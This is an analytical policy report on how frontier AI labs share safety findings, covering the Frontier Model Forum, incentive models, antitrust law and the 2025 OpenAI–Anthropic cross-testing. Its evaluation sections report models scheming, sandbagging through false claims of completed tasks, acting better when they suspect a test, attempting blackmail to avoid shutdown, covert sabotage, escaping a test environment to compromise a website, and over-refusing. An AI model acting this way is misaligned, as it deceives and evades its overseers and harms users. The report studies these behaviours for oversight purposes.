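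The Forum does some work on alignment. In January 2026 it published a brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how far overseers can rely on a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. But the information-sharing agreement covers only vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, and much alignment research does not clearly fit any of these categories.

| What a lab might want to share | Closest category | How well it fits |
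|---|---|---|
| A training method that makes models more honest | None | Poorly, because it is a remedy rather than a weakness, threat or dangerous ability |
| Evidence that a model gives dishonest answers without any attacker | Vulnerabilities | Possibly, if "weaknesses" includes faults that arise in training |
| Evidence that a model can work around its developer's controls | Capabilities of concern | Fairly well, because the category includes model autonomy |
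| Data, code and failed runs from an alignment experiment | None | Poorly, unless they help to explain one of the other findings |

The table is an interpretation of the published categories, and the confidential text may be broader. But reports of problems with a particular model seem to fit the categories more easily than reports that a method works. This is a serious gap for reviewers because a lab's claim to have solved part of the alignment problem is the kind that most needs checking, since the lab may rely on the method when it releases a more powerful model.

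The permitted uses do not include reviewing a rival's research. Under the entry on safety research, a recipient could use a rival's finding about deception to design a better test for deception. Adding review to the list would not oblige anyone to supply material, and the published terms do not require members to hand over records or answer a reviewer's questions.

The gap need not be permanent, since the Frontier Model Forum describes the three categories as what it covers "at this stage" and says it aims to refine the arrangement over time. A members-only channel could suit alignment findings that a lab is unwilling to publish, because the lab's lawyers and press office might let it send five other firms a message they would never let it make public. The objection is that those five firms are the competitors most able to profit from a good training method.

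### Why the Forum keeps the scope narrow

The Frontier Model Forum defended the agreement's narrow scope in its May 2026 brief. It argues that precise categories bring together the teams building defences against particular risks and give them information they can act on. Under a vague mandate, participants may flood each other with material that lacks context or clear relevance, or the right people may never receive an important finding because nobody has the job of handling it. On this view, narrow scope also keeps firms taking part.

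This is a good reason not to send alignment papers through a channel built for urgent warnings, since an engineer trying to block a new jailbreak should not have to search for the warning among fifty research reports. It is a weaker reason to have no research channel at all, because the Forum could create a separate one, with different staff and longer deadlines, or leave the work to another body. Either option would be consistent with the Forum's own advice to define an institution's purpose before building it.

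Narrow scope also does little to answer other criticisms of the Forum, including that its agreement is voluntary. The agreement gives nobody the power to demand the finding a lab would most like to keep to itself, and a reviewer often needs that finding. Voluntary sharing may well produce more candid messages, though, because a legal duty to share could lead firms to send the minimum.

Keeping the agreement's text secret is harder to defend than keeping the findings secret, because most of the rules for handling findings do not need protection. The US government publishes the terms of use for Automated Indicator Sharing, its service for exchanging signs of cyberattacks. The Forum could likewise publish its rules on who receives a message, whether the sender can remain anonymous and what happens to a firm that misuses it. Outsiders could then judge whether the agreement protects the public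 or mainly the members.

xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, which limits what sharing can achieve even when it works perfectly. If all six members block a jailbreak, an attacker can try it on a comparable model from a company that never received the warning. Sharing helps most when the members' models are much more capable than other companies' models, because the attacker then has to use a weaker one.

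The Forum's dependence on its members' fees is another problem. If the six members paid equal fees, each would have provided about $500,000 in 2025, a sixth of the Forum's revenue but a trivial sum for any of these companies. Losing a member over an unwelcome judgement would therefore hurt the Forum much more than the member. This matters little while the Forum only circulates warnings and writes guidance, but would matter a great deal if it began to judge its members' work. SAFA, the self-regulatory body that three members are planning, according to Stan, could have the same problem if the labs pay for it.

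There is also no published outside measure of the Forum's results. An outsider would need the missing figures on how much members share, as well as how many recipients acted on the findings and how long they took. An auditor could check this without publishing any jailbreaks.

### Why a lab might withhold a finding

A lab may withhold a finding even if it believes that everyone would gain from sharing. Suppose two labs each have one finding. Sharing a finding benefits each lab by 2 units, for instance because it stops a criminal group from practising on either model and prevents a scandal that would damage the whole industry. But the lab that shares it loses 3 units through staff time, legal risk and reduced advantage.

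If both labs share, each saves 2 from its own finding and 2 from the other's, and pays 3, for a net gain of 1. If only Lab A shares, it saves 2 and pays 3, so it loses 1, while Lab B gains 2 and pays nothing. If neither shares, both get 0. So Lab A does better by withholding, whether or not Lab B shares: it gets 2 instead of 1 if Lab B shares, and 0 instead of −1 if Lab B does not. Lab B faces the same choice, so both withhold and miss the gain of 1 each, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

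The table shows what Lab A gains in this case and under two changes.

| What the labs choose | Sharing costs 3 | Sharing costs 1 | Sharing costs 3, release only if both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only Lab A shares | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Lab B shares | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cost falls to 1, Lab A does better by sharing in either case. It gets 3 instead of 2 if Lab B shares, and 1 instead of 0 if Lab B does not. More generally, let *b* be the amount each finding saves each lab and *c* the cost of sharing it. Sharing is in a lab's own interest when *c* < *b*, and both labs gain from mutual sharing when *c* < 2*b*. The dilemma arises when *c* lies between *b* and 2*b*, here between 2 and 4. Standard contracts, secure software and clear legal advice can reduce *c*, and reducing it is probably the Forum's most useful contribution.

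Making release conditional helps without reducing the loss from sharing. Suppose an intermediary holds each lab's finding until it has both, and a lab loses 3 only when its finding is released. Lab A can no longer receive Lab B's finding without sharing its own. It gains 1 by sharing if Lab B also shares, and loses nothing if Lab B does not. However, a lab could submit something worthless to obtain its rival's real discovery. The intermediary would have to check that both findings were genuine before releasing them, which takes technical skill and the trust of both labs.

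Repeated dealings can also sustain sharing. Suppose each lab stops sharing for good once the other withholds, and let *δ* be how much a lab values a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. Sharing every time is worth 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …, or 1/(1 − *δ*). Withholding once is worth 2 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when *δ* is at least one half, so labs that expect to deal with each other for years should be able to keep sharing. But a lab has to notice that its rival withheld something, which is hard when nobody else has heard of the finding.

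Having six members increases the gains from sharing, but each firm still has an incentive to withhold its findings. If each shared finding brings all six firms a benefit of 2 and its sender a loss of 3, each firm has a net gain of 9 when everyone shares. A firm that withholds while the other five share gains 10.

Economists have studied richer versions of this problem in computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that decide how much to spend on security and can learn from each other's efforts. It finds that sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security at lower cost. But without suitable incentives, each firm tries to benefit from what others spend and breaks its promise to share, so firms spend too little on security.

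Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic about sharing between competitors. In their model of two competing firms, sharing is more valuable when customers see the products as close substitutes, and larger firms benefit more. Sharing and spending on security also reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier model firms that share spend less. Frontier labs are large and sell similar products, so by this model they should gain much from an arrangement like the Forum's.

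Both models concern security information, and they apply better to jailbreaks than to alignment research. A jailbreak reveals little about how to build a better AI model, so a lab that shares one gives up much less than if it shared a training method. Security information is the most prominent category in the Forum's account of what members have shared. This is roughly what we would expect given the incentives, although the agreement's narrow scope could also explain it.

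### What happened in cybersecurity

Low costs are not enough to keep organizations sharing information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that companies and public bodies use to automatically exchange signs of attack, such as malicious internet addresses. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A major federal contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns, and the agency had no adequate plan for recruiting and keeping participants.

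The loss of one large contributor explains much of the fall, so the audit is weak evidence that firms were withholding findings to exploit one another. It is better evidence that a sharing system can depend heavily on a few participants. The Forum has only six members, and some of them probably find many more jailbreaks than others. If one of those members shared less, the channel could lose much of its value without losing any members.

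An earlier audit by the same office, in 2022, partly supports the Forum's case for narrow scope. It found that indicators often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. In the two-lab example, a warning that nobody can use has no benefit, so even a small drawback is enough to discourage sharing. The Forum's smaller and more selective exchange may avoid this, but nobody has published a comparable examination of it. The inspector general could document both problems because the office had access to the programme's records and no stake in its success.

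The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit founded by competing security companies, deals with the incentive problem more directly. It requires members to contribute a minimum amount of threat intelligence and scores their submissions. This resembles conditional release, because a company has to give in order to receive. The Forum has not announced any minimum contribution. It could probably introduce one for jailbreaks, since recipients can test whether a submitted jailbreak works. A minimum for alignment research would be much harder to enforce, because somebody would first have to review the research to judge its value.

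## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other directly

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with no third party between them. Both published their findings on 27 August. The labs have since replaced all six models involved, so the results are a poor guide to the systems on sale in December 2026. The results are still useful evidence of what rivals can learn from each other without a broker.

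### Models, access and safeguards

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Behaviours | Following instructions in the right order of priority, resisting jailbreaks, factual errors, scheming | Helping with misuse, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
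| Method | Existing internal tests with few changes | Automated auditors and hand-written scenarios |

The labs tested each other's models through an API, which let them send prompts and receive answers without either lab handing over its model weights. Each relaxed some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests, but the models kept the refusals they had learned in training. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that OpenAI did not offer GPT-5 because it had not yet released the model. GPT-5 came out in early August, so OpenAI was already replacing the tested models when the findings appeared.

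### What OpenAI found

OpenAI (2025) first tested whether models put a developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, users tried to trick the model into revealing a password in the developer's instructions, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In another, users pressed the model over several messages to break a rule, and the Claude models did slightly better than o3. But OpenAI's testers had found the prompts for that second test by attacking OpenAI's own models, so it targeted the weak points of only one company's models.

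The main jailbreak test put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguises, such as a translation into another language. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored a little below o3 and o4-mini. The score reflects only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so a few grading errors can lower it noticeably. OpenAI staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. For example, when a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, the grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4 for advising the landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to everyone. But the Claude models were vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense, which they tended to treat as questions about history.

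The labs' models differed most in how they handled factual questions without web search. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of them, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more mistakes. On one of the two tests, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right, and another answers all 100 and gets 50 right. The first gives 35 fewer wrong answers, but also 35 fewer right ones. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

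To test for scheming, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, built 13 scenarios in which an AI agent could gain by breaking a rule or lying. In one, the agent received an impossible programming task, and the testers checked whether it falsely claimed to have finished. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and averaged the scheming rates. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 has the same average, 7.7%, as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in all of them. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never or rarely schemed.

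o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did poorly. There was almost no difference between the two companies, even though OpenAI had developed the scenarios by probing its own o3-mini. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and they may have behaved better because of it.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic used AI agents for much of its testing. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude generated thousands of simulated conversations with the models. An investigator agent also carried out 50 open-ended investigations per model, each about 100 turns long. Hand-written scenarios gave models a chance to do something harmful, such as leaking documents or denying someone medical care.

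The models differed most in how they handled misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. o3 and the Claude models were much more resistant. Every model was sometimes sycophantic, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a user's delusions after initially resisting.

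All the models would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if a scenario gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out sabotage unnoticed, the Claude models succeeded most often. Anthropic attributed this mainly to their greater general skill at long tasks. o4-mini was relatively effective given its general skill at long tasks.

Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures. That finding is fairly credible because it went against Anthropic's interest. The tests may also have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, because most of them had models use tools through plain text, which is not how OpenAI recommends using its API. However, Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score the conversations, which may have biased the results.

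Anthropic's findings on misuse deserve more suspicion because they were unflattering to a competitor, but OpenAI wrote that they broadly matched its own work on disallowed content. It added that GPT-5 had improved in this area.

Each lab also found that the other's models refused too much. In Anthropic's extreme scenarios, o3 refused inappropriately most often, about 4% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. OpenAI had found the opposite on factual questions, where Anthropic's models refused more often. Both can be true because a model may be cautious about facts and relaxed about strange requests. But a reader who saw only one lab's results would probably misjudge which company's models were more cautious.

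### What the design left out

Each lab chose its own tests and ran them with its own tools. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons, partly because each lab knew its own models better, and it warned against sweeping claims. Anthropic's tests covered whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which OpenAI described as less conventional than its usual tests. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, said no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests. A common set of tests would have made the scores easier to compare, but might have left out those that only one lab had thought of.

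The two labs also had no referee. OpenAI decided by itself that its grader had scored the Claude models unfairly, and said so. If OpenAI had kept quiet, or had denied an error that Anthropic complained about, nobody could have ruled on the matter.

No third party held any of the material, so each lab collected its rival's outputs directly, despite the risk of distillation. Such access also depends on the rival's goodwill. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

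Neither lab examined the other's unpublished research, which is the largest omission for cross-lab review. They tested how finished models behaved but did not check whether the methods behind them worked as claimed. For example, the tests gave mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes models safer, though OpenAI took Anthropic's results as outside support for that view. o4-mini, a reasoning model, was among the models that most readily helped with misuse, and OpenAI's own scheming tests showed no consistent advantage for reasoning models. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's training records could have checked whether reasoning or something else in o3's training made it safer.

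All six models were already on sale, so the findings also came too late to stop a release and could only influence patches and later models.

A lab can test a competitor's public model without arranging a mutual exercise. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, a free tool released in October 2025 that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026), whose authors included researchers from Anthropic and UK AISI, described models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling data. A formal agreement can still give a lab things that an ordinary customer lacks, such as relaxed safeguards and clear permission to run tests that a developer's usage policy forbids.

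### The agreement that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic later tried to reach a legal agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September 2026. They took place before that summer's security incidents. In one of these, in July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts.

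The Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarised reporting that, earlier in 2026, the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests for weaknesses and dangers. Each would get API access to the other's commercially available models, but not to unreleased ones. Both reportedly promised not to retain the other's data from the tests.

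These cautious terms would have made the arrangement firmer than the 2025 exercise, but testers would still have had to wait until the public could use a model. If the promise on data covered the models' answers, a tester who found something alarming would also have had to delete the best proof of it.

The companies abandoned the deal at some point, and neither has explained why. The account of its end is second-hand. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) took it from a podcast, The AI Daily Brief, which attributed the decision to "unknown reasons". The word "neared" in The Information's headline is consistent with the deal having been abandoned.

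Ehsan's explanations are the familiar worries about trade secrets, distillation and liability. A fear of exposing trade secrets fits the reported terms poorly, because any competitor can already buy access to a commercial model. Distillation is more plausible, although the promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent it. The concern about liability would apply even to a model already on sale. None of this shows what the companies' lawyers thought, and the cause may have been more ordinary, such as a shortage of staff.

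In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety issues with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said this work had been under way for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This wider cooperation does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had returned to their testing agreement, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that they had.

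### Musk and Suleyman on rival testing

Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with both labs, had been calling for something similar since the summer. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that the leading companies should at least hold a call "once every few weeks" to discuss safety and security, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Musk wanted rivals to review models before release and governments to step in only as a last resort.

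Musk gave more detail at the All-In Summit on 15 September, before The Information published its story, so his remarks were not a reaction to the failed deal. 李 published a partial transcript in Chinese in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Musk proposed that each company open its API to competitors before releasing a model, so they could run their own safety tests. He argued that developers cannot assess their own work because they stop seeing their mistakes, and that models may learn to pass familiar tests without becoming safer. He said companies could start immediately, without new regulation.

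Musk's plan goes further than the abandoned agreement because it covers unreleased models. He expected audits of the access logs to reveal any attempt at distillation, but the logs would record only the prompts a tester sent, not what the tester later did with the answers. He also suggested making the tests open-source, which could make it easier for models to learn them, something he was worried about. Tools like Petri that generate new scenarios would reduce that problem.

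Ehsan, again relying on the podcast, quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as calling cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months". Suleyman's reaction is known only second-hand. Microsoft is not neutral, since it owns about 27% of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic. Ehsan also raises the objection that if two dominant labs certify each other, they may make it harder for smaller companies to compete without making anyone much safer.

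### What a broker could change

A broker could remove several of the obstacles that OpenAI and Anthropic faced, but competition law would remain a concern because the labs would still have to agree to use the broker. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers are already suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow AI development.

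| Obstacle | Could a broker remove it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab uses different tests | Yes | The broker can run the same tests on both labs' models under the same conditions |
| Nobody can rule on marking errors | Yes, if both labs accept its rulings | The broker has no product of its own to defend |
| A rival collects the model's outputs | Mostly | The broker can run the tests and pass on only the findings, but must then protect the outputs itself |
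| A rival would see an unreleased model | Mostly | The broker can test the model without giving the rival access, though its findings may still reveal something |
| A lab can withdraw access | No | The broker also needs the lab's permission, unless a contract or law secures access |
| A written warning creates legal risk | No | The lab has received a warning whoever sent it |
| Models may recognise that they are in a test | No | This is a scientific problem, and neutrality does not solve it |
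| Labs disagree about how cautious a model should be | No | The broker can choose a standard, but test results cannot prove it right |

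## Competition law and liability when rivals share safety information

Competition law already limits what the Forum's members discuss. Meserole told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even in discussing ways to spot distillation, and had kept them from discussing countermeasures at all. Schnabel and Crane quote him in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* and argue for a change in the law. Two labs that hired the same broker would face similar antitrust questions, because they would still be cooperating. They would also have to consider liability, since a written warning can later help prove that a lab knew about a danger.

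### How US law treats an exchange between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, known as per se violations, without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which first requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by producing a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

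Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that even an exchange of prices is not automatically illegal, and that the structure of the industry and the nature of the information matter most. An exchange looks more suspect if a few firms dominate the market, or if the information is recent, identifies particular companies, and concerns prices, costs, output or future plans. Firms that know such things about each other can compete less without making a deal. For example, Lab A can cancel a price cut planned for April if it learns that Lab B will not release its next model before June.

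Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, the antitrust risk of sharing safety information depends heavily on what they exchange. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said jointly that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. They reasoned that such information is usually technical and very different from a price list. The same is true of most jailbreaks, which reveal almost nothing about prices or launch dates. A warning about a capability of concern carries more risk because it may describe an unreleased product.

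### Why an agreement to delay is riskier

Suppose Labs A and B each plan to release a model in March, but agree to wait until June so they can test whether the models could help someone make biological weapons. For three months customers have less choice, and neither lab has to fear that the other will take its business. Schnabel and Crane warn in Just Security that a court could see this as a restraint on output, potentially a per se violation.

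Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. A lab can still argue that sharing jailbreaks gives customers a safer product, because better quality is a benefit of competition, but it would have much more trouble arguing that the public is safer when labs compete less.

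In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest US carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to slow their introduction. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Each lab is free to delay a release on its own. If Lab A warns Lab B about a flaw and both separately decide to wait, they have not made an agreement. But a plaintiff might ask a court to infer one from the messages and the timing. Private plaintiffs can sue without a government agency, and those who win can collect three times their damages. Consumers are already suing four AI companies over an alleged slowdown pact.

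### What a third party changes

A third party can reduce the risk by filtering what reaches the rival. It might report that a safeguard fails against a certain technique but leave out the model's launch date.

US agencies used to give formal reassurance to some third-party exchanges. Their policy statements on health care, last revised in 1996, included a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey if it met these conditions:

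- A third party managed it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody could work out an individual provider's figures from the results.

Companies in other industries treated these conditions as a rule of thumb. The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. A senior department official argued that algorithms can extract useful signals from old, pooled data, and that an intermediary can make coordination easier. That September the department sued Agri Stats, which collects detailed data from meat processors and sends them reports on one another.

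A broker for safety review would have had to rely on the rule of reason even before the safety zone was withdrawn in 2023. The zone required at least five contributors, which ruled out a broker serving two labs. Six labs might also have failed to qualify if one of them supplied 40% of the data. The zone protected old and anonymous statistics, whereas reviewers need recent evidence about a named model.

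A more serious danger is that the broker becomes the centre of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common partner (the hub). To prove that the competitors conspired with each other, a plaintiff must show an agreement connecting them, called the rim. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's case against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. Each toy maker agreed on the understanding that its competitors would too.

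A broker could bring about an agreement between rivals even with good intentions. If it told Lab A that Lab B would hold its model until September provided Lab A did the same, and both accepted, the labs would have agreed to a delay without speaking to each other. A plaintiff would have much less evidence of an agreement between the labs if the broker told each lab only that its own model had failed a test and left each to decide what to do.

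The table applies these principles to several kinds of cooperation. The ratings are inferences from older cases about other industries.

| What two labs might share or agree | Likely antitrust risk | What a broker could change |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak and the prompts that trigger it | Low | Little, though it can remove details about customers |
| Safety test results for a model on sale | Low to moderate | It can pass on the findings that matter for safety and leave out the rest |
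| The abilities and launch date of an unreleased model | High | It can describe the danger and withhold the date |
| Prices, or spending on computing power | High | It can keep the figures from the other lab |
| A promise to delay a release | Very high | Little, and it may become the hub |

A broker could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. In 2014 the department said it would not challenge the security company CyberPoint's proposed platform for members to share cyber threat data. Schnabel and Crane object that such requests often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. Schnabel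 and Crane think labs will rarely be able to use the Act, because fast research seldom has a formal contract. Both objections are weaker for a standing review programme, which would need a written contract anyway and could wait some months to begin.

EU law is at least as strict about intermediaries. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines apply it to information that reaches a rival through a third party. The third party may be liable too. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings and collected sales data for cartels of chemical makers. Article 101 also covers agreements on technical development. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not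 to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Labs that agreed to delay a model for safety would have a better motive, and Article 101 would allow the delay if they could prove that it was indispensable to a benefit consumers share and did not eliminate competition.

### The Banks–Schiff proposal

On 23 July 2026, Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a Senate bill to exempt some cooperation on AI security from antitrust law. Schiff and Banks (2026), in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, define six risks that it would cover:

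- theft, distillation, weaponisation or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- autonomous self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of any of these outcomes
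- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could exchange information and assistance on these risks, and agree to delay or limit AI development or release to reduce them. "Assistance" includes software, data and staff, and the permitted purposes include testing and evaluation. A lab could therefore probably send researchers to check whether a rival's model evades oversight. This would protect cross-lab review much more clearly than the Forum's list of permitted uses.

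However, the bill requires the purpose to be exclusive, meaning that any other purpose can play no more than an insubstantial part. A jailbreak report could meet this standard, but a training method that makes a model more honest might not, because it also makes the model easier to sell. A company that receives information must use it only for a covered security purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. In court, the company would bear the burden of proving its good faith and exclusive purpose.

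The exemption for sharing does not cover price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. The one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), presents most of these as remaining illegal in general, but the bill's text applies the list only to sharing, not to coordinated delay. Before coordinating a delay, companies must instead send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The department would have to keep that notice from the public, so customers and smaller developers might never learn of it. The Attorney General could seek a court order to stop cooperation likely to increase the covered risks overall.

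The wording would also affect the choice of broker. The bill protects dealings between "non-Federal entities", a term it borrows from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That Act's definition includes private organisations but excludes foreign governments. A non-profit broker would qualify, but UK AISI apparently would not.

Supporters tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Latta (2026) offered the House an earlier version in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. It required notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department, and let either agency defeat the exemption by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith. The July bill dropped the FTC's role.

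Reports differ on what happened in the Senate. In mid-September, Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said the proposal was part of the defence bill. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, though "sought" in the headline suggests that it had since run into trouble. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists introduction as the separate bill's only recorded action. In early December there was no public sign that Congress had passed either version.

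### Whether labs need an exemption

OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. He pointed to airlines' long history of cooperation on safety. His position is reasonable for warnings and shared test methods. But he did not describe the labs' plans in enough detail for outsiders to judge, and OpenAI, which was already in talks with its rivals, had an obvious reason not to suggest that the talks needed special permission.

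AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman is suspicious of the idea, which the administration calls "moat-digging." The worry is that leading companies would use safety to protect their position. A delay by the leaders alone would do little to protect it, because everyone else would have time to catch up. Shared standards that small developers could not afford to meet would protect it much better.

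Schnabel and Crane reply that uncertainty alone deters useful cooperation. In-house lawyers cannot quickly tell researchers what they may say to a rival, and the agencies made this harder in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. New guidance would help, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or prevent claims under state law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also writes that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation such as joint safety testing.

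Schnabel and Crane rely partly on off-the-record remarks by lab employees, and they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. A lab that does not want to help a competitor may use antitrust law as an excuse. Schnabel and Crane also disclose that the Law Reform Institute, through which they developed an earlier proposal, advised the bill's sponsors.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which does not name them. Most opposed a statutory exemption, and only one or so would accept it. The most common view was that the rule of reason is adequate but guidance would help. One contributor warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited *Professional Engineers* as a reason why agencies should not weigh safety against competition,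 but still wanted guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. A third preferred direct regulation of AI.

The two camps disagree more about agreements to delay releasing a model than about sharing jailbreak reports. Guidance like the 2014 cybersecurity statement would probably give lawyers enough confidence to approve ordinary warnings and carefully filtered reviews. It could not protect labs that agreed to delay a release, because a customer could still sue. Whether Congress should protect such agreements depends largely on whether labs would use them mainly to reduce danger or to avoid competition.

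### How a warning creates liability

An antitrust exemption would not protect a lab from lawsuits by people harmed by its model. Suppose Lab B receives a warning in March that a jailbreak gets its model to help attack hospital networks. Lab B does nothing, and in May criminals use the jailbreak. A hospital suing for negligence would want to show that Lab B could have foreseen the attack, and the warning would be strong evidence. Ehsan suggested that worry about this kind of liability may have contributed to the end of OpenAI and Anthropic's testing agreement.

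A warning can change whether a company is negligent. Under the formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm, or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose a fix costs $200,000 and an attack would cause $500 million of damage. If Lab B reasonably puts the chance of an attack at one in 10,000, the expected damage is $50,000, and leaving the flaw alone is not negligent. If a credible report from a rival raises that estimate to one in 100, the expected damage is $5 million, and Lab B must either pay for the fix or explain why it did not believe the report.

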